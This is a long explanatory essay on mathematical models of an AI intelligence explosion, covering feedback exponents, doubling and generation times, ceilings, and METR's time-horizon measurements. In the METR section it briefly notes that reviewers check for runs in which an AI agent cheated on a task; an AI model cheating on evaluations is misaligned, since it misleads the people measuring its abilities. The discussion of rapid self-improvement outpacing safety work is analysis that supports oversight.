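Population, world output and information technology have all grown faster than exponentially over their longest records, contrary to Felten's claim that virtually nothing does. The claim does hold for the world economy since about 1960. The straight lines in the table cover two centuries at most, so they are weak evidence for a general law that progress is exponential.

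The upward bends are no better for predicting dates. The feedback in von Foerster's equation depended on people having more children as technology improved, and the equation failed because they stopped doing so. But by then, the population growth rate had risen about a thousandfold, according to Christiano's figures. Whether AI could produce a similar rise depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

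## How self-improvement changes the growth equation

Defenders of the intelligence explosion can accept that technology has grown exponentially so far. They usually reply that people designed every generation of computers, and faster computers did not give those people faster brains. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) extends this argument to all of history, noting that agriculture, science and computing brought large gains but nobody could use them to build bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI system that did AI research could use its gains to improve itself. The technology's growth rate would then depend on its current level, and a line that had been straight on a logarithmic scale could bend upward.

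### Solomonoff's shrinking doubling times

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) put this argument into equations. At the time, the cost of computing halved about every four years. He assumed that the halving time depended on the number of computer scientists, and that machines would eventually join them. Once the artificial computer scientists matched the human ones, the cost would halve in two years instead of four.

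Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the argument and quotes a shorter version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. This version assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of research. When AI systems reach human level and take over the research, the first doubling takes two years. The systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. These times never add up to more than four years, so any number of doublings fits within four years, compared with only two if the research did not speed up.

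In a mailing list post, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) explained that he had meant the series as an illustration of positive feedback, not a plausible forecast. He added that nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that AI systems would have exactly the same abilities as people.

Solomonoff's own model starts more slowly, because people do all the research at first. Let c be the size of the computer science community, including machines, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let R be the yearly spending on AI. Then:

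dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

In the first equation, the community grows each year by the machine capacity that the year's budget buys. In the second, the growth rate of computing power per dollar, x, is proportional to the size of the community, c, with a as the constant of proportionality. When a is 0.173, a community of size 1 doubles x every four years. Together the equations give dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R. Once c is large, the c² term dominates, so a community twice as large adds members four times as fast and doubles in half the time.

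An R of 1 means that, at the starting price, a year's budget would buy machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff calculated that c would then become infinite after 4.62 years. With an R of 0.1 this would take 11.11 years, and with an R of 0.01 it would take 21.51 years, so cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long. He thought an R of 0.1 was realistic. He estimated that ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would cost $100 million by about 2025, and he imagined spending $10 million a year.

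In that case the community takes more than five years to double and nearly ten to grow tenfold. It reaches a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before the equations make it infinite. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years. His critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling. Their fall had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that it took a kind of faith to count on others not yet discovered.

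### Reinvesting the gains

Self-improvement compounds only if the gains from each improvement are used to make further improvements. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) illustrates this with a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. He buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, which he also spends. His cumulative earnings now rise by $100,500 a year, so their growth is still linear. If he instead holds $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the interest, his holdings grow exponentially, at 4 percent a year. Yudkowsky compares the single bond to a compiler, a program that translates other programs and makes them faster. The compiler can speed itself up once, but then has nothing left to improve.

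Reinvestment turned the man's straight line into an exponential, and Yudkowsky then applies the same step to a curve that is already exponential. He imagines that the engineers who design computer chips are themselves software running on those chips. He considers the scenario unrealistic but uses it because the calculation is simple. Let y be the research time the engineers have experienced. If chip speed grows exponentially with research time, it equals e^y in suitable units. The engineers experience time in proportion to chip speed, so dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which becomes infinite at time C. If chip speed takes 18 months to double the first time, it takes nine months the second time and four and a half the third, so C is three years away.

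The scenario shows why the historical record can't settle the dispute. Chip speed might grow exponentially with calendar time or with the time researchers spend working. As long as the researchers are people, they do one year of research per calendar year, so both hypotheses predict the same straight line on a logarithmic plot. The predictions differ once the researchers speed up. Yudkowsky prefers the second hypothesis because progress is caused by research, not by the passage of time alone.

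### People and computers working together

The change from human to machine research can be gradual. In his second post for Princeton CITP, Felten said that believers in a singularity must explain why it hasn't happened already. One answer comes from a model by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Sandberg describes. The model adds the work of computers to a constant amount of human work. If computers contribute V times as much as people do, computing power grows at a rate of g(1 + V), where g is the rate that people achieve alone.

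The table shows the result if people alone would double computing power every two years.

| Computers' contribution compared with people's | Growth rate compared with people alone | Time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times | 13.3 years |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 6.9 years |
| 100% | 2 times | 2 years |
| 1,000% | 11 times | 3.3 months |

Thirteen years before the end, growth is only 1 percent faster than it would be without computers, too little to notice on a logarithmic chart. When computers contribute as much as people, the time left is exactly one of the old doubling times. The model therefore predicts a long straight line before the feedback matters, but the same line would appear if the feedback never mattered.

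The model also assumes that computing power grows exponentially with knowledge. Moravec thought this was probably far too optimistic, but he found that several weaker relationships between the two still led to a singularity. In the simplest version of the equation, a single number determines how weak the feedback can become before the singularity disappears.

### The feedback exponent

Suppose a technology at level A improves at the speed dA/dt = kA^r. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(r − 1). If the feedback exponent r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. If r is 1, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted this equation to population, with their constant B equal to r − 1.

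For any r other than 1, the solution is A^(1 − r) = A₀^(1 − r) + (1 − r)kt, where A₀ is the starting level. As Ord notes, an r of 0 gives a straight line on ordinary axes, and an r of one half gives growth with the square of time. When r is above 1, the right-hand side falls steadily to zero at a finite time. The left-hand side is A raised to a negative power, so it can approach zero only if A grows without limit. This happens at t = 1/((r − 1)g₀), where g₀ is the initial growth rate. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

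All three curves in the next table start at 1 with a growth rate of ln 2 a year (about 69 percent) and differ only in r.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 months | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| After 1 year | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 |
| After 2 years | 2.9 | 4 | 10.6 |
| After 2.885 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| First doubling | 1.2 years | 1 year | 0.85 years |
| Each later doubling, compared with the last | 1.41 times as long | equally long | 0.71 times as long |
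| Time to grow a thousandfold | 88 years | 10 years | 2.8 years |

On a logarithmic plot, the three curves start with the same slope, and after three months they are still within 2 percent of one another. The slope shows how fast the technology is growing now, but only the bend shows r, and the bend takes time to become visible. Someone who measured a growth rate of 69 percent and knew nothing else could not tell whether a thousandfold improvement was three years away or 88 years away.

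Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n. With k and the starting level both set to 1, the solution is (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 gives a singularity at t = 1, an exponent of 1.5 at t = 2, and an exponent of 1.01 at t = 100. Moravec was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity, then found that any exponent above 1 was enough. The singularity moves further into the future as the exponent approaches 1, and there is no singularity when the exponent equals 1.

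The equation has a singularity whenever the exponent r exceeds 1, but if r is only slightly above 1, the singularity may be too distant to matter much in practice. With r at 1.01 and the starting growth rate in the table, the singularity is 144 years away, and each doubling takes 99.3 percent as long as the last. For the first few decades, the curve would be almost indistinguishable from an exponential.

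A feedback loop doesn't always make growth faster than exponential. In a mathematical appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil makes the speed of computing proportional to the world's knowledge, and the yearly gain in knowledge proportional to the speed of computing. Knowledge then grows at a constant rate, because r is exactly 1. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said he found an exponent above 1 hard to justify theoretically. His fuller model does accelerate, but only because he assumes that spending on computing grows at its own steady rate. His doubt depends on treating this spending as independent of knowledge. Sandberg points out that if spending also rose with knowledge, the model would have a finite-time singularity.

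Yudkowsky compares the returns on improving intelligence to the multiplication factor of a nuclear reactor, which is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. This factor is easy to confuse with r because it also has a threshold at 1, but a constant factor above 1 produces exponential rather than hyperbolic growth. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, the factor was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. For intelligence, Yudkowsky expects a "fizzle" below 1, a "combustion" like the growth of today's economy slightly above 1, and an explosion far above 1. Such an explosion could be very fast exponential growth.

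### Harder ideas and duplicated work

Economists split the exponent into parts that they can try to measure. Ord starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, a fourfold improvement in the technology halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve.

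With a fixed number of researchers and a β above 0, growth is slower than exponential, because the growth rate falls with every advance. But if the number of researchers grows exponentially at a rate n, technology can too. The growth rate of A settles at λn/β, where the extra researchers exactly make up for the extra difficulty. Jones thought this was how technology had kept growing exponentially. A straight line on a logarithmic plot is compatible with steeply diminishing returns, as long as the number of researchers keeps growing exponentially.

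AI changes where the researchers come from. Let A now be the efficiency with which AI systems use computing power, and suppose they can do research as well as people. With a total amount of computing C, the research labour available is L = CA. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. Putting CA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, this is the equation dA/dt = kA^r with r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies useful research by 2^λ and the difficulty of the problems by 2^β. Growth is hyperbolic only if λ is larger than β, which means that useful research grows faster than difficulty. With a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.4, r is 1.3 and each doubling takes 81 percent as long as the last. Swapping the two values gives an r of 0.7, and each doubling then takes 23 percent longer than the last.

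As Ord acknowledges, Solomonoff and Moravec linked AI labour to hardware progress in the same way decades earlier. But Solomonoff suspected that λ might be greater than 1 for machines. In an afterthought to his essay, he argued that multiplying a machine's capacity by n would multiply its scientific productivity by much more than n. Human scientists communicate through slow, narrow channels such as speech, while the parts of one large machine can share all their information. However, thousands of copies of one AI system might have the same ideas and duplicate more work than thousands of people with different educations, which would lower λ.

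Ord also warns that the model describes a "labour explosion", in which AI systems become cheaper to run but no more intelligent. He suggests that this may make it a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky argues that a chimpanzee could not do in four years what a person does in one, even though its brain is about a quarter the size. If extra labour can't make up for lower intelligence on some problems, a model that counts only labour could miss most of the effect of self-improvement.

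The meaning of r also varies between papers. Some writers on AI research use it for the ratio λ/β, which also equals 1 at the threshold but generally differs from the feedback exponent elsewhere. For example, a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.3 give a ratio of 2 but a feedback exponent of 1.3. Either number shows which side of the threshold growth is on, but only the exponent works in the doubling-time formulas above.

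### Computers already help to design computers

Some critics reply that feedback is not new. Yudkowsky says Tim Tyler, a commenter on his posts, claimed that Moore's law is already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Tyler said he had not used those words but was happy to defend the position. In his view, culture and machines have long been improving human intelligence step by step.

*Sustained Strong Recursion* proposes testing the strength of a self-improvement loop by changing the level of the technology and seeing how much its speed of improvement changes. Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, without the knowledge behind them. He guessed that the doubling time would fall from 18 months to about 17. With computers from ten years in the past, it might rise to 19. If the engineers were themselves running on the chips, hardware six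 doublings ahead would make progress 64 times as fast.

These guesses imply different values of the exponent r. Ten years of 18-month doublings make computers about a hundred times as powerful. In the first case, that hundredfold improvement speeds up research by 6 percent, so r is about 1.012 and the singularity would be about 175 years away. In the second case, research speed rises in proportion to computing power, so r is 2. If the first guess is correct, Tyler could be right that the loop exists, and Yudkowsky right that it is too weak to bend the line noticeably.

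The exponent of 1.012 is only an illustration. Yudkowsky did not work at Intel, and neither he nor anyone else in the exchange had data on how much of the work depended on computing. When one commenter objected that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old computers together and pay a little more.

One general reason to expect weak feedback from tools is that people still do part of the work. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of an algorithm can run faster and the rest cannot, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. The same limit applies to research in which a tenth of the work proceeds at human speed. Better tools would make the line on a logarithmic chart steeper for a while, but it could not keep bending upward unless AI took over the remaining tenth as well. This limit helps the defenders explain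 the past, but it also means that AI could do most of the research without causing an explosion.

The history of population is better evidence on whether feedback can make a line on a logarithmic plot curve upward. If Kremer is right about the feedback loop between population and technology, human and machine research differ less than the standard reply implies. For thousands of years, people used their gains to support a larger population, which could invent more, even though they could not use them to improve their own brains. The objection that feedback was always present would then support the claim that feedback can make growth faster than exponential.

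### If returns are logarithmic

Felten accepts that machines could improve machines, but suspects that the returns are as weak as in his chess-based model for Princeton CITP. In that model, the yearly gain in intelligence is proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence. A machine with an intelligence of 10,000 would gain intelligence only four times as fast as one with an intelligence of 10, so its percentage growth rate would be 250 times lower. Over any short stretch, the model behaves like dA/dt = kA^r, with an r of 0.43 at an intelligence of 10 and 0.11 at 10,000. On a logarithmic chart, the line would flatten quickly even though each machine was better at design than the last.

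Yudkowsky calls a similar outcome the "intelligence fizzle". In this scenario, the number of possible designs grows exponentially with their complexity, and researchers find the easy improvements first. Millions of machines with the ability of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only slightly more than one would, so they would not be worth building.

Felten based his suspicion on computational complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. He said his knowledge of the field made weak returns seem very plausible, though he didn't claim to know. Many of the field's results concern the hardest cases of a problem, or exact solutions. A designer of AI systems needs only to improve on the current design, which may be much easier than finding the best possible one. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether machine design is as hard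 as Felten suspects.

Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence against logarithmic returns. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each gain in mental ability required exponentially more searching, the later step should have been far slower. He calls this summary incredibly oversimplified. It also assumes that the two steps were of similar size and that natural selection favoured intelligence about equally during both. The comparison is evidence against the most severe form of diminishing returns, but it concerns blind selection acting on brains, and engineers improving software may face a different kind of difficulty.

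### How long growth would have to keep accelerating

Thorstad's objection is broader than Felten's because it doesn't depend on a particular equation. Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion requires growth to stay exponential or faster while intelligence rises by several factors of ten. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. He compares most research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. He adds that even a slow decline in research productivity adds up to a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

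The decline in research productivity does compound, but so does the supply of AI researchers. β measures that decline, and a β above 0 rules out hyperbolic growth only if it is at least as large as λ. Thorstad therefore has to show not just that ideas are getting harder to find, but that they get harder to find faster than better technology adds to research.

Thorstad gives an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that machines had been doubling in capability every 18 months with roughly constant research effort, which makes β zero in Jones's notation. Bostrom also assumed that a system's contribution to research would be proportional to its capability, which makes λ equal to 1 and r equal to 2. In Thorstad's summary of the model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Moravec's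 equation gives nearly the same figures if it starts with people and computers contributing equally and a doubling time of 18 months.

Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor research needed an eighteen-fold increase in effort to keep Moore's law going. Assuming constant effort is a serious error in Bostrom's argument, but if λ is 1, correcting it only lowers the exponent r from 2 to about 1.8. At one doubling every two years, those 43 years contain about 21 doublings, so each took about 14 percent more effort than the one before, which gives a β of about 0.19. If AI systems did the research, each doubling of computing power per dollar would let the same budget run twice as many of them, far more than the 14 percent increase needed to keep pace.

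The calculation favours Bostrom too much in one respect. The eighteen-fold figure covers capital as well as labour, and AI researchers could not multiply laboratories and chip factories just by running on better hardware. Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. This counts against Bostrom's model, in which capability itself doubles, but less against a model that counts researchers, because faster chips can run more copies of a system even if no copy becomes more intelligent.

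Chalmers defends strong returns differently, arguing that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As support, he notes that Alan Turing invented the computer while an average person invents nothing important, though the difference in their ability is fairly small. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had taken the easy ideas. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but worse at design. Both criticisms seem right. Neither Turing's example nor the record of Moore's law can show that r will stay above 1 through a thousandfold improvement.

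Thorstad is right to demand strong evidence for hyperbolic growth that lasts through many factors of ten, but exponential growth shouldn't be assumed by default either. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, growth is exponential only if r is exactly 1, which Ord says economists call a "knife-edge" case. Past growth could stay close to exponential without that coincidence because the number of researchers kept rising for reasons outside the feedback loop. If AI systems supplied the researchers, the growth rate would rise or fall unless λ and β happened to be equal.

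A shorter acceleration could also have large effects. In the worked example above, a thousandfold improvement takes 10 years if r is 1 and 2.8 years if r is 1.5. If r were 1.5 only until the technology had improved tenfold, which takes about two years, and then fell to 1 because the easy ideas had run out, the technology would keep growing at the higher rate it had reached, doubling about every four months. The thousandfold improvement would then take 4.1 years. If r instead fell to 0.5 after the first tenfold improvement, the thousandfold improvement would take about 10 years, as long as with exponential growth throughout.

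## Growth faster than exponential that never reaches infinity

The equation dA/dt = kA^r makes the speed of improvement a power of A. Under this assumption, growth is exponential if r is exactly 1 and becomes infinite at a finite date if r is any higher, so a growth rate that keeps rising always leads to a singularity. Ord shows that with other formulas, or with a feedback loop that takes time to complete, the growth rate can rise forever while A stays finite at every date.

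### The blow-up condition

Let f(A) be the speed of improvement at level A, so that dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

A becomes infinite, at time t*, if and only if the total is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to be above zero at every level, because progress would stop at any level where f(A) was zero.

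Doubling times illustrate the condition. If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter and the one after that an eighth. These times add up to one unit, at which point A reaches a singularity. If instead dA/dt = A log A, using the natural logarithm, and A starts at 2, the first doubling takes 0.69 units, the second 0.41, the third 0.29 and the tenth about 0.1. These times also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so A is finite at every date. A thousand doublings take 6.9 units and a million take 13.8.

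The growth rate in this equation is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually outgrows every exponential. The solution is A₀^(e^t), a double exponential, in which the logarithm of A itself grows exponentially. On a logarithmic plot, it therefore looks like an ordinary exponential on ordinary axes. Kelly's point about phantom singularities applies again, because a line that looks vertical on a logarithmic plot shows that growth has accelerated, not that A will reach infinity in finite time.

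Moravec had found almost the same equation in 2003. He solved dx/dt = x(1 + log x) and got a "vastly fast double exponential, but without a singularity". Squaring the factor (1 + log x) produced a singularity. Multiplying the original right-hand side by the logarithm of the logarithm of x instead gave a triple exponential, again without a singularity, and he suspected that the pattern continued.

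These differences concern what happens as A approaches infinity and may not matter at levels that any machine could reach. At a level of one billion, A log A gives a growth rate of about 20.7 per unit of time, while A^1.01 gives only 1.23. Of the two, only A^1.01 leads to a singularity, but its growth rate does not overtake the other until A is about 10^281.

Ord suggests that A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A, because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. He credits the same idea to Kurzweil, who preferred this equation to one with an exponent above 1 because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord still considers the case narrow. If ideas got slightly harder to find, so that the first A in A log A became A^0.99, growth would eventually be slower than exponential. If it became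 A^1.01 instead, there would be a singularity.

### Growth of 10, 20 and 30 percent

Growth at a rising percentage rate need not lead to a singularity, though it is easily mistaken for the start of one. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would be about 310 times its starting size after one year and about 81 million times after two. But each month's growth multiplies it by a finite number, so it is finite at every date. Ord's smooth version of the pattern, e^(0.05t²) with t in months, grows even faster and also stays finite.

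Doubling times show how this growth differs from hyperbolic growth. As the instantaneous growth rate rises from 10 to 20 to 30 percent a month, the doubling time falls from 6.9 to 3.5 to 2.3 months. A hyperbola's doubling time falls by the same amount every month, so after falling from 6.9 months to 3.5 in one month, it would reach zero a month later.

Real measurements of intelligence are too rough for this test. Ord also notes that the blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, so we can't tell from finite data whether a singularity lies ahead without strong assumptions about the formula. He would count a growth rate that rises with A as limited evidence for an explosion.

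### Loops that take time

In a differential equation, each gain starts contributing to the next one immediately, but real feedback takes time. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. In AI research, a step may last months or years. Ord calls the duration of one turn of the loop the "generation time", a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

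Suppose again that dA/dt = A² and that A starts at 1. The solution is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one unit of time. Now suppose instead that the system works at a fixed level throughout each turn and gains A² only at the end, so that each turn takes A to A + A². Starting from 1, A becomes 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and after that its number of digits roughly doubles at each turn. If every turn takes six months, A will have 209 digits after five years. It will still be finite, because only finitely many turns fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The same would be true if each turn added e^A.

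The continuous version reaches infinity because its gains compound infinitely often. If one turn of the loop takes one unit of time, A has reached 2 when the continuous version becomes infinite. With two half-length turns, each adding half of A², A would reach 2.6 by that time. With ten turns, each adding a tenth of A², it would reach 6.1. Using more and shorter turns can raise A above any finite value, but A stays finite unless the number of turns is infinite.

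### The Singularity Theorem

Ord turns this observation into what he calls the Singularity Theorem. If a loop improves A in separate turns, A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the lengths of the turns add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. He calls the requirement on turn lengths the Zeno condition, because it is the condition for completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. The gains don't have to grow. Adding 1 to A every turn produces a singularity if each turn takes half as long as the one before.

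A loop whose turns shorten too slowly never reaches a singularity, however large the gain from each turn. In one of Ord's examples, the nth turn takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. If the unit is a year and A starts at 1, A has about 620 digits after four turns, which take just over two years. But the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total, so there is no singularity. In another example, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. Infinitely many of these turns fit into about 101 years, by which time A is infinite, but a year earlier it has risen by only about 460. A loop that leads to a singularity can therefore grow far more slowly, over any period people care about, than one that does not.

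Generation time, the length of one turn of the loop, differs from doubling time, which also depends on how much each turn adds. A loop that doubles A every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples A every two seconds, but half the generation time. The table compares two loops that start with A at 1 and have a first turn of six months. In the fixed-length loop, every turn takes six months and increases A to A + A². In the shortening loop, each turn only doubles A but takes half as long as the last.

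| Turn | Fixed-length loop: level reached | Doubling time during the turn | Shortening loop: level reached | Doubling time during the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 months | 2 | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 | 3.8 months | 4 | 3 months |
| 3 | 42 | 2.1 months | 8 | 1.5 months |
| 4 | 1,806 | 1.1 months | 16 | 0.75 months |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 0.55 months | 32 | 0.38 months |

The doubling time falls towards zero in both loops, but the fixed-length loop is finite at every date, while the shortening loop becomes infinite after 12 months. The doubling times alone show only that both grow faster than exponentially. Determining whether either is heading for a singularity also requires knowing how long its turns last, so Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the initial training of a model and for later reinforcement learning.

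### A floor on generation time

Yudkowsky's series, in which successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, satisfies both conditions of the theorem. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades, and designing a better initial training process takes months. An AI system might take only seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and helps it carry out tasks, but it would soon run out of improvements if the model stayed the same. AI might make all these loops much shorter, but Ord expects each to have some minimum length.

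Once the turns stop shortening, the shape of the curve depends on the gain per turn. If each turn adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. If each turn adds a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential again, at a higher rate than before. Ord thinks a return to exponential growth is quite plausible.

Suppose that no doubling in Yudkowsky's series can take less than a week. The first seven doublings take almost four years, and A then doubles every week. This minimum removes the singularity, but A still grows by a factor of about 4.5 million billion in a year of weekly doublings. On a logarithmic plot, the line would be straight again and 104 times as steep as one for a quantity that doubled every two years. No technology could keep growing that fast for long without reaching some other limit.

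### Ceilings and S-curves

Ord lists several possible ceilings on ability, some well below the limits of intelligence itself. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use computing power much less efficiently than some other design could. AI systems may lack training data about things people rarely put into words. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and would find chaotic systems hard to predict.

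Modis thought that the ceiling on computing was fairly close. He extended Kurzweil's chart to 2045 and got supercomputers that perform 6 × 10^23 operations per second. He placed the knee of the curve at that date and held that a ceiling is less than 100 times as high as the knee, so he put the final limit below 10^25. Multiplying by his factor of 100 gives 6 × 10^25, but either figure is far below the 10^50 and beyond that Kurzweil forecast.

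Modis also thought in 2006 that Moore's law had only about a thirtyfold increase left. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades. At that rate, it would have grown more than 3,000-fold since 2006. Modis was counting transistors on a chip, so this doesn't refute his estimate, but it suggests that the limit of one technology is a poor guide to the limit of computing as a whole.

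His claim that all natural growth is logistic has another weakness. A logistic curve can only bend downward on a logarithmic plot, because its growth rate always falls. Modis showed that world population in the twentieth century fits a logistic very well, but the population growth rate had risen over the centuries before that, so a quantity can grow faster than exponentially even if it has a ceiling.

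A ceiling can take effect very late. Suppose a quantity A follows a hyperbola that would become infinite in ten years, and a ceiling K at a million times the starting level multiplies its speed of growth by 1 − A/K, the same factor that turns an exponential into a logistic. When A reaches 10 percent of the ceiling, it has grown 100,000-fold, and its growth rate is still 90 percent of what it would be at that level without the ceiling. Its line on a logarithmic plot keeps bending upward until A reaches half the ceiling, about an hour after the pure hyperbola would have become infinite.

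The example supports Ord's point that a hyperbola can cover a very large range of capabilities even if it holds only briefly. But the example doesn't include a minimum generation time. At its fastest, the quantity would double about every 15 minutes, so such a minimum would probably end the acceleration much earlier. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect frictions to bend hyperbolic growth into an S-shape long before any singularity. They add that nobody knows where those frictions will take effect for AI research, because its automation has only just begun.

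Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, argued that limits make self-improvement unimportant. Since computers can only get so large and so fast, he said, self-improving machines would end up in the same place and "just get there a bit faster". He is right that such limits would rule out a singularity, but whether machines would arrive only "a bit" faster depends on how far away the limit is. If people alone doubled A every two years, they would take about 6.6 years to reach a limit ten times the present level, while Yudkowsky's series with a one-week floor would take a little under four. If the limit were a million times the present level, people would take 40 years and the series would take only 4.2. Machines might also end up in a different place, since Ord notes that some explosions could stall at lower levels than others.

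### The phases of an explosion

If a floor on generation time takes effect before a ceiling on ability, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. On a logarithmic plot, they would look like this:

1. While people do all the research, the line is straight and fairly shallow.
2. As AI takes over more of the research, the turns of the loop get shorter and the line bends upward.
3. When the turns can't get any shorter, the line is straight again but much steeper.
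4. As A nears its ceiling, the line flattens until it is level.

On this account, doubling times measured only before the bend, or only after it, would be constant. So a constant doubling time is compatible both with an explosion that has not yet begun and with one that is well under way. A hyperbola could fit the early part of the bend but not all of it, because the growth rate rises more slowly as it nears its new level.

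The line has a steep straight stretch only if each turn keeps adding about the same percentage and the ceiling is high enough. In Yudkowsky's series with a one-week floor, A grows 128-fold before the turns stop shortening. If the ceiling were lower than that, the line would go from bending upward to flattening, with no steep straight stretch in between.

Ord warns that progress could be dangerous even without a lasting change in the shape of the curve. If human-only progress would follow the path A(t), a constant tenfold speed-up gives A(10t), or ten years of human-only progress every year. Ord thinks AI would probably speed up its own development more than it sped up safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's ability to respond. Each new model could also be a larger jump from the last, leaving less chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate ability. A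 company three months behind the leader would trail by the equivalent of two and a half years of human-only progress, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

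## Doubling times in AI since 2019

The record of AI progress goes back only to about 2019, so it is much shorter than the records of population or computing. On a logarithmic plot, it probably bends upward once, in 2024. Data from one company, Anthropic, show a second bend in late 2025, but data for the whole field do not clearly show it yet.

Much of the argument concerns one chart, METR's plot of AI models' time horizons against their release dates. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang, who called the chart "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

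### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon in METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the measurement works.

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.
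2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.
4. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which this curve crosses one half.

Agents usually finish the tasks much faster than the people whose times define the horizon. The horizon also averages uneven results. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

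The tasks are cleaner than most real work because they are self-contained and a program can check the answers. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project, so an expert who knows the code would often be quicker.

### Three doubling times from one record

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives the doubling times before and after the change, with confidence intervals in brackets where METR reported them.

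| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129 to 211) | 130.8 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

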